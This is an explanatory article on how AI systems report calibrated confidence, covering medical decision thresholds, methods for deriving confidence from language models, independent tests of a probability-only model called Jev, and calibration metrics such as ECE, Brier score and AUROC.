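# Calibrated confidence reporting by AI systems in high-stakes decisions, and proposed requirements to disclose uncertainty

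## What a confidence score is and what calibrated means

A confidence score is a number, usually from 0 to 1 or 0% to 100%, that gives an estimate of how likely an AI system's output is to be right. The output might be a diagnosis, a translated sentence or the answer to a legal question. A system is calibrated if its scores match how often it is right at each level, so that about 80% of the outputs it scores at 80% are right. Calibration matters most where people act on the output and a mistake can do serious harm, as in medicine, law and public administration. It also underlies proposals to require the makers or users of AI systems to disclose how uncertain those systems are.

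Suppose a ten-year-old comes to an emergency department with pain in the lower right abdomen. An AI system takes in the blood results, the ultrasound report and the doctor's notes, and returns "acute appendicitis, 90% confidence". The child either has appendicitis or does not, so surgery on this one child cannot show that 90% was the right number. An inflamed appendix would fit a score of 60% or 99% just as well. The number is right if, across many children, about nine in ten of the diagnoses the system scores at 90% are correct. *Calibration of Probabilities* (Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips, 1976), a review of research on human judgment, makes the same point about a person who rates statements as 0.7 likely to be true. One such statement proving false does not discredit the person, but if only 25 out of 10,000 prove true, something is wrong with the ratings.

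Whether a system is calibrated depends on which children one counts. Lichtenstein and colleagues describe an experiment from 1960 in which listeners tried to identify one of five words through noise and rated their confidence each time. Averaged over the five words, the listeners looked well calibrated, but they tended to be overconfident about the words that were hard to make out and underconfident about the easy ones. Likewise, among children given a score of 90%, a diagnostic system could be right for 97% of the teenagers and 75% of the toddlers, and the overall average would hide the difference. In *Calibration*, a 2019 paper on medical risk models, Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues call it "utopic" to expect correct probabilities for every combination of patient characteristics. They also warn that a model built where a disease is common may overestimate risk where the disease is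 rarer. This is a case of distribution shift, a difference between the cases on which developers tested a system and the cases on which it is used. A claim of calibration is therefore always about a particular population, and the hospital has to ask whether its own patients resemble that population.

### Accuracy, calibration and ranking

A system is overconfident when its stated confidence is higher, on average, than the share of its answers that are right. If 70% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right, it is overconfident at that level. If 95% are right, it is underconfident.

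Neither failing shows up in accuracy, the share of answers that are right. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) compares a 5-layer image classifier of 1990s design with a newer 110-layer one on a standard set of photographs in 100 categories. The newer network classified more photographs correctly, but its average confidence was well above its accuracy, while the older network's confidence and accuracy nearly matched. Language models have shown similar gaps. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) tests models on multiple-choice questions from the United States medical licensing examination. When GPT-4 gave its chosen answers an average probability of 0.96, 93% of them were right. When its predecessor, GPT-3.5, gave a similar probability, 55% were right. Both models are now old, but the comparison shows why a doctor needs to know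 a system's track record to interpret its confidence scores.

Calibration alone is not enough to make a confidence score useful. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, give the example of a model that attaches 0.7 to every answer and is right 70% of the time. The model is perfectly calibrated, but its scores don't help a user find the wrong 30%. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, gives a similar example from weather forecasting, in which it rained on three of ten days. A forecaster who cannot tell one day from another does best to announce a 30% chance of rain every day. On Brier's scale, where 0 is perfect and 2 is the worst, that forecaster scores 0.42. The ten actual forecasts in the example, which rose and fell with the weather, scored 0.19.

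The constant forecast lacks ranking ability, which is how well scores place right answers above wrong ones. The usual measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Statisticians call this property discrimination, and in medical risk models it means giving higher risks to patients who have the disease than to those who do not. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so a system can inflate every score by the same amount without changing it. A hospital that wants the AI to put the most urgent scans at the top of a list may need little more than good ranking, but a doctor deciding whether to operate needs the score itself to be accurate.

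### Why the number matters to a decision

Suppose, for the child in the emergency department, that treating a healthy child does one unit of harm and sending home a child with appendicitis does nine. If p is the probability of appendicitis, the expected harm is 1 − p from treating the child and 9p from sending the child home. These are equal when p is 1/(1 + 9), or 10%, so the doctor should treat the child only if p is above 10%.

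Two American physicians, Pauker and Kassirer, published the general form in the 1970s. If B is the benefit of treatment to a patient who has the disease and H its harm to a patient who does not, the threshold is 1/(1 + B/H). The rule can also be used to infer a doctor's values from their habits. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who would do no more than ten biopsies to find one high-grade prostate cancer. This doctor's threshold is 10%, which implies that they regard a missed cancer as nine times worse than a needless biopsy. Another doctor, or a patient who dreads invasive procedures, may set the threshold higher. Real doctors seem to work in roughly this way. In *Two Studies of Good Clinical Judgment*, Christensen-Szalanski found that most of the physicians studied appeared to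 act on a cut-off probability of pneumonia, though the cut-off varied widely between physicians.

An overconfident score can lead a doctor to make the wrong treatment decision. Suppose sending an ill child home does 9 units of harm, treating a well child does 1, and the system returns "no appendicitis, 95% confidence". If the score is calibrated, 5 of every 100 such children are ill, so sending them all home does 45 units of harm and treating them all does 95. The doctor therefore sends the child home. But if the system is right in only 85% of the cases to which it gives 95%, 15 of the 100 are ill. Sending them all home then does 135 units of harm and treating them all does 85, so the doctor has made the worse choice by trusting the score.

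Overconfidence matters less for the original output, "acute appendicitis, 90% confidence". Even if such diagnoses are right only 60% of the time, 60% is far above the 10% threshold, and the doctor should treat in either case. It would matter a great deal for a dangerous treatment. If the harm to a healthy patient is four times the benefit to a sick one, the threshold is 80%, and a stated 90% that is really 60% leads to an operation that should not take place. The harm from miscalibration therefore depends on where the error falls relative to the threshold. Lichtenstein and colleagues cite work by von Winterfeldt and Edwards which found that fairly large errors in probability do little harm in most real decisions. They name two exceptions. The first is a decision where the payoff changes steeply around the threshold. For example, a doctor who puts a probability at 0.45 when it should be 0.35,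 with a threshold of 0.4, chooses the wrong treatment. The second is a decision where both the stakes and the errors are very large, as in studies of nuclear power safety, where overconfident estimates at several levels of an analysis compound one another.

Good ranking does not protect against this. Vickers and colleagues imagine dividing every risk from a prostate cancer model by ten. The order of the patients, and so the AUROC, would not change, but a man with a 40% risk would be told it was 4% and would decline the biopsy. Van Calster and colleagues describe a comparison of two British models of cardiovascular risk in 2 million patients. The models ranked patients almost equally well, with an AUROC of 0.771 for QRISK2-2011 and 0.776 for NICE Framingham, but QRISK2-2011 was well calibrated while NICE Framingham overestimated risk. If treatment started at a 20% risk, QRISK2-2011 would select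 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74, and NICE Framingham would select 206. Choosing by AUROC alone would favor NICE Framingham, even though it would select nearly twice as many men for treatment.

The threshold rule is a simplification that, in its basic form, assumes no further test is available. In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), Pauker and Kassirer added a second threshold, so that a doctor withholds treatment at low probabilities, treats at high ones and orders a test in between. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues point out in *The threshold model revisited* (2018) that the classic formula fails when the disease is the event that treatment is meant to prevent, such as a recurrent blood clot, because it counts the same harm twice. They also include the patient's own weighting of benefits and harms. These refinements change only the thresholds, and the doctor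 still needs a probability that can be taken literally to compare with them.

### What a disclosure rule can ask for

A requirement to "disclose uncertainty" could mean any of three things, each involving different work by different people. Regulators commonly distinguish the organisation that develops or markets an AI system (the provider) from the organisation that uses it in its work (the deployer).

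Per-case disclosure means telling the user how uncertain the system is about the output in front of them, such as the "90%" on the screen in the emergency department. Guo and colleagues argued that a diagnostic network should hand control to a human doctor when its confidence is low. That requires a score for each patient, because an average over all patients doesn't show which cases are doubtful.

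System-level disclosure means publishing how a system performs on average, for example in its instructions for use or in a model card (a public summary of a model's properties and test results). For the appendicitis system, the provider might report that 88% of the diagnoses scored near 90% were correct in a test on several thousand children. In medicine, the TRIPOD reporting guidelines for studies of prediction models already recommend reporting calibration, but many studies omit it. *Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice*, a review of risk models for heart surgery, notes that calibration is the performance measure that studies of machine learning models in medicine most often leave out. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense also found no calibration results in the public reports on nine recent general-purpose language models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, although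 OpenAI had included some in its report on GPT-4.

A decision log records what an AI system received, what it returned, how confident it was, and what its users then did. Tversky and Kahneman, quoted by Lichtenstein and colleagues, observed that people could learn how well calibrated they are by keeping a tally, but that nobody naturally groups events by the probability they once gave them. In an experiment by Fischhoff and Beyth, people recalled giving higher probabilities than they really had to events that later happened, and lower ones to events that did not. A hospital that relies on its doctors' impressions of the AI instead of a log risks the same error. The log also needs to include the eventual diagnosis alongside the score, or nobody can compute how often the system was right.

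A confidence score of 90% means little until someone has tested the system. A provider's test results may not apply to another hospital's patients, and the hospital would find that out by keeping a log that includes outcomes.

### From weather forecasts to chatbots

Meteorologists worked on these problems long before computer scientists did. In 1906 W. Ernest Cooke, the government astronomer of Western Australia, weighted each of 1,951 predictions by his confidence in it; 98.5% of those he marked "almost certain" came true, against 78.7% of those he marked "doubtful". To discourage forecasters from misstating their beliefs, Brier, at the United States Weather Bureau, introduced an early proper scoring rule in 1950, which gives the best expected result to a forecaster who states an honest probability. The national weather service began issuing rain probabilities to the public across the country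 in 1965, according to *Probability forecasting in meteorology*. In a year of forecasts from 1967 and 1968, Lichtenstein and colleagues found an average gap of only 0.03 between stated probability and observed frequency for the period just ahead. Most other people did far worse. When asked for a range that should contain the true value of some quantity 98% of the time, they gave ranges that missed it in 20% to 50% of cases. *Physicians' Use of Probabilistic Information in a Real Clinical Setting* (Christensen-Szalanski and Bushyhead, 2009), a reprint of an earlier study, found that physicians at an outpatient clinic overestimated their patients' probability of pneumonia.

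Neural networks at first seemed to avoid the problem. A 2005 study by Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana found that they typically gave well-calibrated probabilities on yes-or-no tasks, so Guo and colleagues were surprised in 2017 to find the larger networks of that time overconfident. They suggested that once a network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, training can still improve its score on those examples by raising its confidence, and a large network has ample capacity for this. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) notes that later work confirmed some of these findings. These classifiers gave a confidence score that researchers could check, but ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, answered in fluent prose without one. Axios' *What ChatGPT can't do* (2023) quoted OpenAI's warning that ChatGPT "sometimes writes plausible-sounding but incorrect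 or nonsensical answers", and OpenAI's help page *Does ChatGPT tell the truth* cautions that the model may express high confidence even when it is wrong. Readers of such prose have only the wording to judge confidence by. In an experiment in *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on 96% of the answers that began "I am certain it's" and on none that began "I'm not completely sure, maybe it's".

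## Getting a confidence score out of a model

A chatbot answers in prose, so anyone who wants a confidence score for an answer has to derive it from something else, such as the probabilities the model computes while writing, its replies to further questions, the spread of its answers to a repeated question, or its internal calculations. Each source requires a different kind of access to the model, and some measure something other than the chance that the answer is right.

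### The probability of a wording

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it assigns a probability to every token that could come next, given the prompt and the text so far. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens it picked gives the probability of that exact wording. This takes almost no extra computation because the model already produces these probabilities, but the user needs access to them. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, had to estimate the probabilities by sampling because many commercial chatbots did not provide them.

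The larger problem is that the result is the probability of a wording, which can be far from the probability that a claim is true. For the child from the emergency department, a model might give 0.4 to "acute appendicitis", 0.3 to "appendicitis" and 0.2 to "an inflamed appendix". Reporting only the first number would give 40% confidence, although the model has put 90% on the diagnosis. Length also distorts the number. Three tokens with a probability of 0.9 each give 0.73, and ten give 0.35, even if the longer answer is just as likely to be right. Researchers often average over the tokens to remove this penalty, but the average still describes the wording. In *Calibrated Decisions at Scale*, a study of police crash reports, Rafe and Das (2026) warn that even the probability of the token "yes" is not the model's belief that the answer is yes.

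The paraphrase problem can be avoided when the possible answers are known in advance. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) listed the options in the prompt with letters and measured the probability of each letter, so every option had exactly one wording. In this format, the largest models from the AI company Anthropic were well calibrated on a wide range of multiple-choice tests. Smaller models did worse, and replacing one of the options with "none of the above" hurt both accuracy and calibration. That weakness is worrying for diagnosis, because the probabilities of the listed options must add up to 1. If the patient has a condition that the list omits, the model spreads its full confidence over wrong answers.

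The training that turns a language model into a chatbot can also make these probabilities less reliable. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers adjust a model towards the answers that people prefer. Tian and colleagues suggest that this rewards a model for putting most of its probability on the preferred answer, whereas a calibrated model would give each answer a probability that matches how often it is right. They found that the procedure generally worsened the calibration of Llama 2, an open model from Meta. Kadavath and colleagues saw a similar effect in their own models, though a simple adjustment corrected much of it on several tests.

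### Asking the model about its own answer

Kadavath and colleagues extended the multiple-choice approach to open questions. The model first writes an answer. A second prompt then shows it the question and its answer and asks whether the answer is true or false. The probability it assigns to "true", called P(True), is the confidence score. Because the score comes from a one-word reply, it isn't split among different wordings of the same diagnosis. The method requires one more short query and still needs token probabilities.

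They tested it on trivia, arithmetic, word problems, story completion and programming. Answers with a P(True) above 0.5 were right more often than the model's answers overall. The scores improved when the prompt also included several of the model's other answers to the same question, which gave it alternatives to compare. The scores were less well calibrated without worked examples in the prompt, and the models tended to find their own answers too plausible. A user who only asks "is that true?" therefore gets a weaker version of the method.

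Tian and colleagues asked the chatbot to state its confidence as a number, a method called verbalized confidence, instead of using token probabilities. It works with any model that returns text and uses a few extra tokens. They tested it on 1,000 trivia questions, 1,000 science exam questions and 817 questions built around common misconceptions, and measured the expected calibration error, roughly the average gap between confidence and accuracy. On the trivia questions, GPT-3.5's stated confidence had an error of 0.068, compared with 0.164 for a version of P(True) and 0.140 for a score based on how often ten sampled answers agreed.

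The phrasing of the request made a large difference. On the science questions, GPT-3.5's error was 0.340 when it answered first and gave its confidence in a second turn, and 0.234 when it gave both together. When the prompt asked for four guesses with a probability for each, the error fell to 0.065. Tian and colleagues took this idea from psychological research showing that people become less overconfident after considering alternatives. Asking the model to reason step by step before answering did not help. A hospital that changes only its prompt may therefore change what a stated 90% means.

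Stated numbers are also coarse, because models tend to write the figures people write, such as 80%, 90% or 95%. If a third of all answers have a stated confidence of exactly 90%, a threshold for human review will send either all of them to a reviewer or none. Tian and colleagues also let models choose from phrases such as "almost certain" and "likely", which they converted to probabilities using a survey of 123 people. The phrases did about as well as numbers, but they cannot separate cases any more finely.

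The advantage of verbalized confidence does not hold for every model. On the science questions, Anthropic's Claude 1 had an error of 0.265 when it stated its confidence, against 0.216 when confidence was measured by agreement between samples. Claude 1 dates from 2023, but newer models also differ from one another. Rafe and Das asked two leading general-purpose models from different companies to state probabilities for the same crash reports, and found that only one was calibrated when compared with human judgments.

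### Asking the same question many times

A chatbot picks its tokens partly at random, so it can give different answers to the same question. If it answers "appendicitis" seven times out of ten, 70% can serve as its confidence score. This method needs only the text of the answers, but ten answers cost about ten times as much to generate as one. With a sample this small, the 95% confidence interval for the underlying share is also wide, from about 35% to 93%. More answers would narrow that range, but Tian and colleagues found that going from 10 to 20 did not meaningfully improve GPT-3.5's calibration.

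Counting agreement requires some way to decide which answers agree. Semantic entropy, which Kuhn and colleagues proposed in 2023 and Farquhar and colleagues developed in *Nature* in 2024 as a way to detect invented answers, groups the samples by meaning. A language model checks whether two answers imply each other, and those that do go into the same group. If pᵢ is the share of samples in group i, the entropy is

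H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

which is low when most of the samples fall into one group and high when they scatter. Suppose that seven of ten answers about the child mean appendicitis, two mean gastroenteritis and one means constipation. The shares are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the entropy is

H = −(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.25 + 0.32 + 0.23 ≈ 0.80 nats

A nat is the unit of entropy for natural logarithms. The entropy would be 0 if all ten answers meant the same thing and ln 10, or about 2.30, if all ten differed in meaning. Grouping answers by meaning matters because ten differently worded versions of "appendicitis" would also score 2.30 if one compared only the wording.

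A hospital could use entropy to decide which answers a person checks first, but a doctor cannot compare 0.80 nats with the 10% threshold for treating appendicitis, because entropy is not a probability. To convert entropy into a probability, someone has to find out how often answers with similar entropy were right in past cases.

Both versions of the method also miss errors that a model makes consistently, because they measure only consistency. A model that has learned a popular mistake can repeat it ten times out of ten, with an entropy of zero. Results from Tian and colleagues show this effect for a score based on simple agreement between samples. For GPT-4, that score's calibration error was 0.078 on trivia and 0.445 on questions built around misconceptions.

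### Reading the model's internal state

While a language model processes a question, it computes many intermediate numbers called activations. Researchers can train a small classifier to predict from these activations whether the model will answer correctly. Kadavath and colleagues added such a classifier to a model and trained it on questions whose answers they could check. The classifier uses the activations at the end of the question to estimate the probability that the model will answer correctly, which they called P(IK), for "I know", before the model has written any answer.

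Once trained, the classifier adds very little computation to a query. It requires access to the model's internals, so only the provider can build one unless the provider has published the model's parameters. It also requires a set of questions with known answers, and the choice of questions limits where the score is valid. After training on trivia alone, the classifier could still predict, to a significant degree, which mathematics, programming and story-completion questions the model would get right. However, its probabilities for those questions were poorly calibrated, which is a case of distribution shift.

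It is also unclear what such a classifier detects. It may have learned which questions are hard in general, rather than which ones this model can answer. To test this, Kadavath and colleagues compared two models of similar ability with different training data. Each was slightly better at predicting its own successes than the other's. P(IK) also rose when the prompt included a source that addressed the question, which suggests that it responds to more than difficulty. Researchers still dispute how much the activations add to what a model will report if asked. *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026) answers "Mostly Not" in its title.

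### Scoring each claim separately

A single confidence score is poorly suited to a long answer. If a letter to the child's family doctor states the diagnosis, a drug dose, an allergy and a follow-up date, an overall confidence of 70% would not show which of them to check. Abbasli, Wang and Toyoda (2026), in *Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models*, split each answer into self-contained claims of at most 15 words and scored each claim.

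The score combines two of the methods above. One part is the share of sampled answers that contain the claim. The other is a verification score, which is the model's stated confidence in the claim or, for open models, the average probability of its tokens. If α is the weight on the first part,

confidence = α × (share of samples with the claim) + (1 − α) × (verification score)

With α at 0.3, a claim that appears in 8 of 10 samples and has a verification score of 0.6 gets a score of 0.66. Abbasli and colleagues chose this weight for each model on separate data where they could, then corrected the scores using examples with known answers. The method can run on text alone, but it can take many queries. An answer with twelve claims and ten samples could take 34: one for the answer, ten for the samples, eleven to extract claims and twelve to verify them.

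The results varied widely between models. On trivia questions, claim-level scoring cut GPT-4o's expected calibration error from 0.090 for a plain baseline to 0.006. For Qwen2.5, a small open model, the error fell from 0.310 to 0.126. But it rose from 0.046 to 0.200 for Llama 3.1 and from 0.044 to 0.123 for Mistral, although Abbasli and colleagues write that it fell for every model. GPT-4o's AUROC also fell from 0.765 to 0.623, which means its scores became worse at separating right claims from wrong ones, the purpose of scoring them.

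On the questions built around misconceptions, GPT-4o's error rose to 0.412, against 0.277 for the baseline. GPT-4o stated false claims fluently and assigned them high confidence, which the pipeline passed on. A rival method, in which one model cross-examines another's answer for contradictions, had an error of 0.112. Abbasli and colleagues conclude that for questions like these a system needs outside evidence or active checking as well as a confidence score.

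Claim scores also need care when a decision depends on every claim being right. Suppose a letter contains twelve claims, each 95% likely to be right, and their errors are independent. The chance that the whole letter is right is 0.95 to the twelfth power, or about 54%. Abbasli and colleagues combine claim scores by taking the average or the lowest, and either method would give 95%.

### Models that return only probabilities

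In September 2026, TypeSafe AI launched Jev, a model that returns scores and writes no prose. AI Engineer's *Jev CEO* dates the early-access release to September 15. The user sends text or data with a list of questions and the permitted answers to each. A question can ask for a choice among up to 255 options, a rating on a described scale, or the probability that a statement is true. Jevals' *What is Jev?* (2026) shows Jev processing a complaint from a customer whose payouts keep failing. Jev gave a probability of 0.97 that the billing team should handle the message, 0.89 that the customer needed a reply that day, and 0.07 that the customer wanted a refund.

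Rahimi, Alemohammad and colleagues (2026) explain in *System One Models for Wireless Decision-Making* that an ordinary classifier's categories are mostly fixed during development, while Jev takes the question and the permitted answers as part of its input, so the same model can sort complaints in one request and grade essays in the next. They also point out that the design guarantees only that the probabilities form a valid distribution, not that they are calibrated.

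TypeSafe calls Jev a "System One" model, after the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's term for fast, intuitive thinking. In Almeida (2026), *Introducing System One Models and Jev*, the company's founder makes several claims for it:

- It responds in 70 to 500 milliseconds, 40 to 200 times faster than leading language models of similar ability on suitable tasks.
- It costs $0.042 per million input tokens, with no charge for output.
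- It "can't hallucinate".
- Its probabilities are calibrated, thanks to a training method called Reinforcement Learning for Calibrated Decisions.

The third claim is true only in the narrow sense that Jev cannot invent an answer outside the list. It can still pick a wrong answer from the list and give it a high probability. The announcement explains "calibrated" as "higher confidence means higher accuracy", which describes ranking ability rather than calibration. Rafe and Das note that TypeSafe had published no measurements of calibration. The company has published results from a customer, Deel, in which Jev's expense categories agreed with human reviewers 86% of the time, compared with 50% for a leading language model. Rahimi and colleagues caution that nobody has documented the data, the sample size or the competing model.

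Imitations of Jev appeared within days. *Jev introduces a new shape of LLM* (Willison, 2026) describes Kev, a set of small models built on an open Qwen model, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (Roitman, 2026) lists others, including Tachyone and DeepOpen. Willison is uneasy about all such models because they return a number with no reasons. A chatbot can explain its answer, though the explanation may be unreliable. Jev doesn't offer one, so a user cannot ask which part of a message made it look like spam. Willison hopes that nobody will use it to rank job applicants.

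### Independent tests of Jev

Deußer, Ramamurthy and colleagues ran the most extensive of the early outside tests (*Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev*, 2026). They sent Jev 346,009 requests from 37 public datasets, for less than $10, with one fixed prompt per dataset and no tuning. They also gave the same requests to two open language models, Qwen3.8-27B and the smaller Gemma-4-E4B, and recorded the probability of each option's code. This is essentially the lettered multiple-choice method from 2022, so the comparison shows what Jev adds to it.

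Jev scored higher than Qwen on 27 of the 37 datasets and higher than Gemma on all of them. Its calibration was no better than Qwen's overall. Averaged over the 33 datasets where Deußer and colleagues could compute it, the expected calibration error was 0.074 for Jev, 0.075 for Qwen and 0.184 for Gemma. A selection of the results shows how much both accuracy and calibration depend on the task:

| Task | Jev: accuracy | Jev: calibration error | Qwen: accuracy | Qwen: calibration error |
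|---|---|---|---|---|
| School science questions | 98.8% | 0.005 | 98.0% | 0.007 |
| Film reviews, positive or negative | 96.5% | 0.019 | 96.5% | 0.018 |
| Sorting requests into 151 categories | 89.5% | 0.025 | 88.8% | 0.037 |
| Reading comprehension in 122 language varieties | 86.7% | 0.015 | 77.8% | 0.081 |
| Questions on biomedical research | 78.7% | 0.129 | 73.2% | 0.124 |
| Logical inference, mostly in African languages | 64.0% | 0.165 | 63.6% | 0.142 |
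| Emotion in short posts | 58.5% | 0.279 | 57.1% | 0.249 |

When Jev chose among options, its probabilities were well calibrated across all answers pooled together, with a calibration error of 0.028. But most of the miscalibration was on the tasks where Jev was least accurate, and was nearly always overconfidence. A user with a hard problem would therefore get the least reliable scores. The scores were still useful for ranking answers. On banking requests of 77 kinds, Jev was right 79.7% of the time overall and 96.3% of the time on the half where it was most confident. A bank could let it handle that half and pass the rest to staff.

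Jev's probabilities were less accurate for yes-or-no questions, especially when a request contained many of them about rare things. Its average probability of "yes" was then 0.209, while the true share was 0.041. Deußer and colleagues attribute this to Jev answering each question in isolation, so that when it checks a text for 28 emotions, it cannot take into account that only one or two usually apply. One such task was to find eight kinds of unfair clause in online terms of service. Flagging everything above 50% gave an F1 score of 0.50, where F1 combines the share of flags that are right with the share of unfair clauses found and 1 is perfect. Setting a separate threshold for each kind of clause, using 1,000 labelled examples, raised the score to 0.75. No threshold worked well for a second legal task, deciding whether clauses in German consumer contracts are void. Jev scored 0.20 because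 it could not separate void clauses from valid ones well enough.

Jev's accuracy also varied by language. On the reading test, it was right 97.2% of the time in English but only 37.4% in Nigerian Fulfulde, against 25% for guessing. Its mathematics results may overstate its ability. TypeSafe lists arithmetic as a weakness, yet Jev scored 94.3% on the calculation-heavy subjects of MMLU, a well-known English exam benchmark, and only 81.4% on similar subjects in a Chinese one. Both open models scored lower on the calculation-heavy MMLU subjects than on the rest. Deußer and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that Jev had seen the questions in training, though they could not confirm it. If so, the calibration measured on such benchmarks may be better than what users get on new questions.

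They then had Jev make a series of decisions in simple games. In blackjack, where it was given all the information it needed, Jev chose the best action 90% of the time, and decisions it made with at least 90% confidence were right 99.9% of the time. In a text game about household tasks, Jev completed 35% of the games, while Qwen completed 54.5%. Jev often repeated actions that had already failed. It chose the same step as an expert program only 17.9% of the time, but its average confidence was 43%. Some of the gap between confidence and agreement arises because the expert searches in a fixed order and other steps could be just as good. Still, Jev's good calibration on single questions did not carry over to tasks where it had to keep track of what it had done.

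Other outside tests also broadly suggest that the scores are informative but need checking. On *OmniDecisionBench* (2026), a newer benchmark that includes images, version 1.14 of Jev had the highest accuracy on choice and yes-or-no questions, and its average calibration error was 4.5%. Porcedda (2026), in *Jev thinks "I don't know", but doesn't say it*, compared the probability of every option with a known distribution, and found that Jev's answers fit that distribution much better if one assumes that it suppresses a third option, "I don't know". *Beyond Calibration* (2026) examines whether Jev's probabilities are consistent with one another.

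Rafe and Das had Jev read 195,857 Texas crash reports and answer 27 questions about each, such as whether the driver had a medical emergency, at a cost of about 15 cents per thousand reports. Measured against 2,416 human judgments, its answers were accurate, with an F1 score of 0.908, but its probabilities were too high on average. Recalibrating the probabilities on those judgments cut their error by a factor of 3.3. They had been too high partly because Jev returned only two decimal places and, in 2.4 million answers, never returned zero. If an event appears in 4 of every 1,000 reports and the lowest possible score is 1%, the scores imply at least 10, even if the model reads every report correctly.

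## Checking whether confidence scores are calibrated

An auditor can check confidence scores, however they were produced, by comparing them with results on cases with known answers. The cases should resemble those the system will meet in use, and the developers must not have used them to build the system. For the appendicitis system, the auditor could use past patients whose final diagnoses the hospital has on file.

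The auditor runs the system on every case, records each answer with its score, and marks the answer right or wrong. The auditor then sorts the answers into bins of similar scores and calculates the average confidence and the share of right answers in each bin. Plotting that share against the average confidence gives a reliability diagram, also known as a calibration plot. For a calibrated system, the points lie on the diagonal, where confidence equals accuracy. Points below the diagonal show overconfidence, and points above it show underconfidence.

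Suppose the auditor has 100 answers. The system gave 60 of them a confidence of 0.9, and 45 of those are right. It gave the other 40 a confidence of 0.6, and 24 of those are right. The reliability diagram has two points. At 0.6 the accuracy is 60%, which is on the diagonal. At 0.9 the accuracy is 75%, which is 15 percentage points below it.

### Four metrics

The expected calibration error (ECE) averages the gaps in the diagram, weighting each bin by its size. If bin m holds nₘ of the N answers,

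ECE = Σ (nₘ / N) × |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

For the 100 answers, the ECE is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.09. The formula ignores the direction of each gap, so an ECE of 0.09 could come from overconfidence, underconfidence or a mixture of both.

The Brier score needs no bins. If pᵢ is the confidence in answer i, and yᵢ is 1 when the answer is right and 0 when it is wrong,

Brier = (1/N) Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

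A right answer at 0.9 costs 0.01 and a wrong one costs 0.81. The average over the 100 answers is 0.222, where 0 is perfect. (Brier's original scale ran to 2 because it added up the errors for both outcomes.) The log score punishes confident mistakes harder:

Log score = −(1/N) Σ [yᵢ ln pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) ln(1 − pᵢ)]

Under log loss, a wrong answer scores 2.30 at a confidence of 0.9 and 4.61 at 0.99. A single wrong answer at a confidence of 1 makes the average infinite. The 100 answers average 0.662.

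Both are proper scoring rules, which means a system cannot improve its expected score by overstating or understating its confidence. For example, if an answer has a true chance q of being right and the system states p, its expected Brier score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q), which is lowest, and therefore best, when p equals q.

AUROC compares every right answer with every wrong one:

AUROC = (pairs in which the right answer scores higher + half of the tied pairs) / all pairs

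The example has 69 right answers and 31 wrong ones, which makes 2,139 right-wrong pairs. The right answer scores higher in 720 of them and ties in 1,059. Counting each tie as half, AUROC is 1,249.5 / 2,139, or about 0.58, which is only slightly better than chance.

Suppose another system gives the same 100 answers but, like the constant forecaster described earlier, assigns them all a confidence of 0.69. Since 69 are right, its ECE is zero, and it would pass a rule that required only a low ECE. The table also shows the effect of correcting the original system by replacing each 0.9 with 0.75.

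| Confidence scores | ECE | Brier score | Log score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.6 | 0.09 | 0.222 | 0.662 | 0.58 |
| 0.69 for every answer | 0 | 0.214 | 0.619 | 0.50 |
| 0.75 and 0.6 | 0 | 0.209 | 0.607 | 0.58 |

The constant score beats the original even on the two proper scoring rules. Splitting the Brier score into three parts shows why. A constant 0.69 would have a Brier score of 0.2139. The original system's ability to separate better answers from worse ones lowers that by 0.0054, but its overconfidence raises it by 0.0135, giving a worse score of 0.2220. Correcting the overconfidence removes the increase and keeps the reduction. An auditor who looked only at the Brier score would not see that the original system's scores contain some useful information, so calibration and ranking need separate measurements.

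Even good results on both do not show that a system improves decisions. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, compared 32 performance measures and recommended reporting AUROC, a calibration plot, the spread of scores for patients with and without the disease, and a measure of usefulness such as net benefit. At a treatment threshold t,

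Net benefit = (true positives / N) − (false positives / N) × t / (1 − t)

ADNEX, for example, is a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. In a test on 894 women, it had an AUROC of 0.91 but underestimated the risk, with 23% more malignant tumours than its probabilities implied. At a threshold of 10%, it selected 414 women with malignant tumours and 164 with benign ones for more extensive surgery, a net benefit of 0.44. Giving every woman that surgery would have had a net benefit of 0.43. The model was therefore useful at this threshold despite its miscalibration, but less useful than its AUROC might suggest.

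### The choice of bins

ECE depends on where the auditor draws the boundaries between bins. Suppose a system gives 50 answers a confidence of 0.81 and 45 are right, and gives another 50 a confidence of 0.89 and 40 are right. The system is underconfident by 9 points in the first group and overconfident by 9 points in the second. If one bin runs from 0.8 to 0.9, its average confidence and its accuracy are both 0.85, and ECE is zero. If the auditor splits that bin at 0.85, ECE is 0.09. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) warns of this kind of cancellation within a bin.

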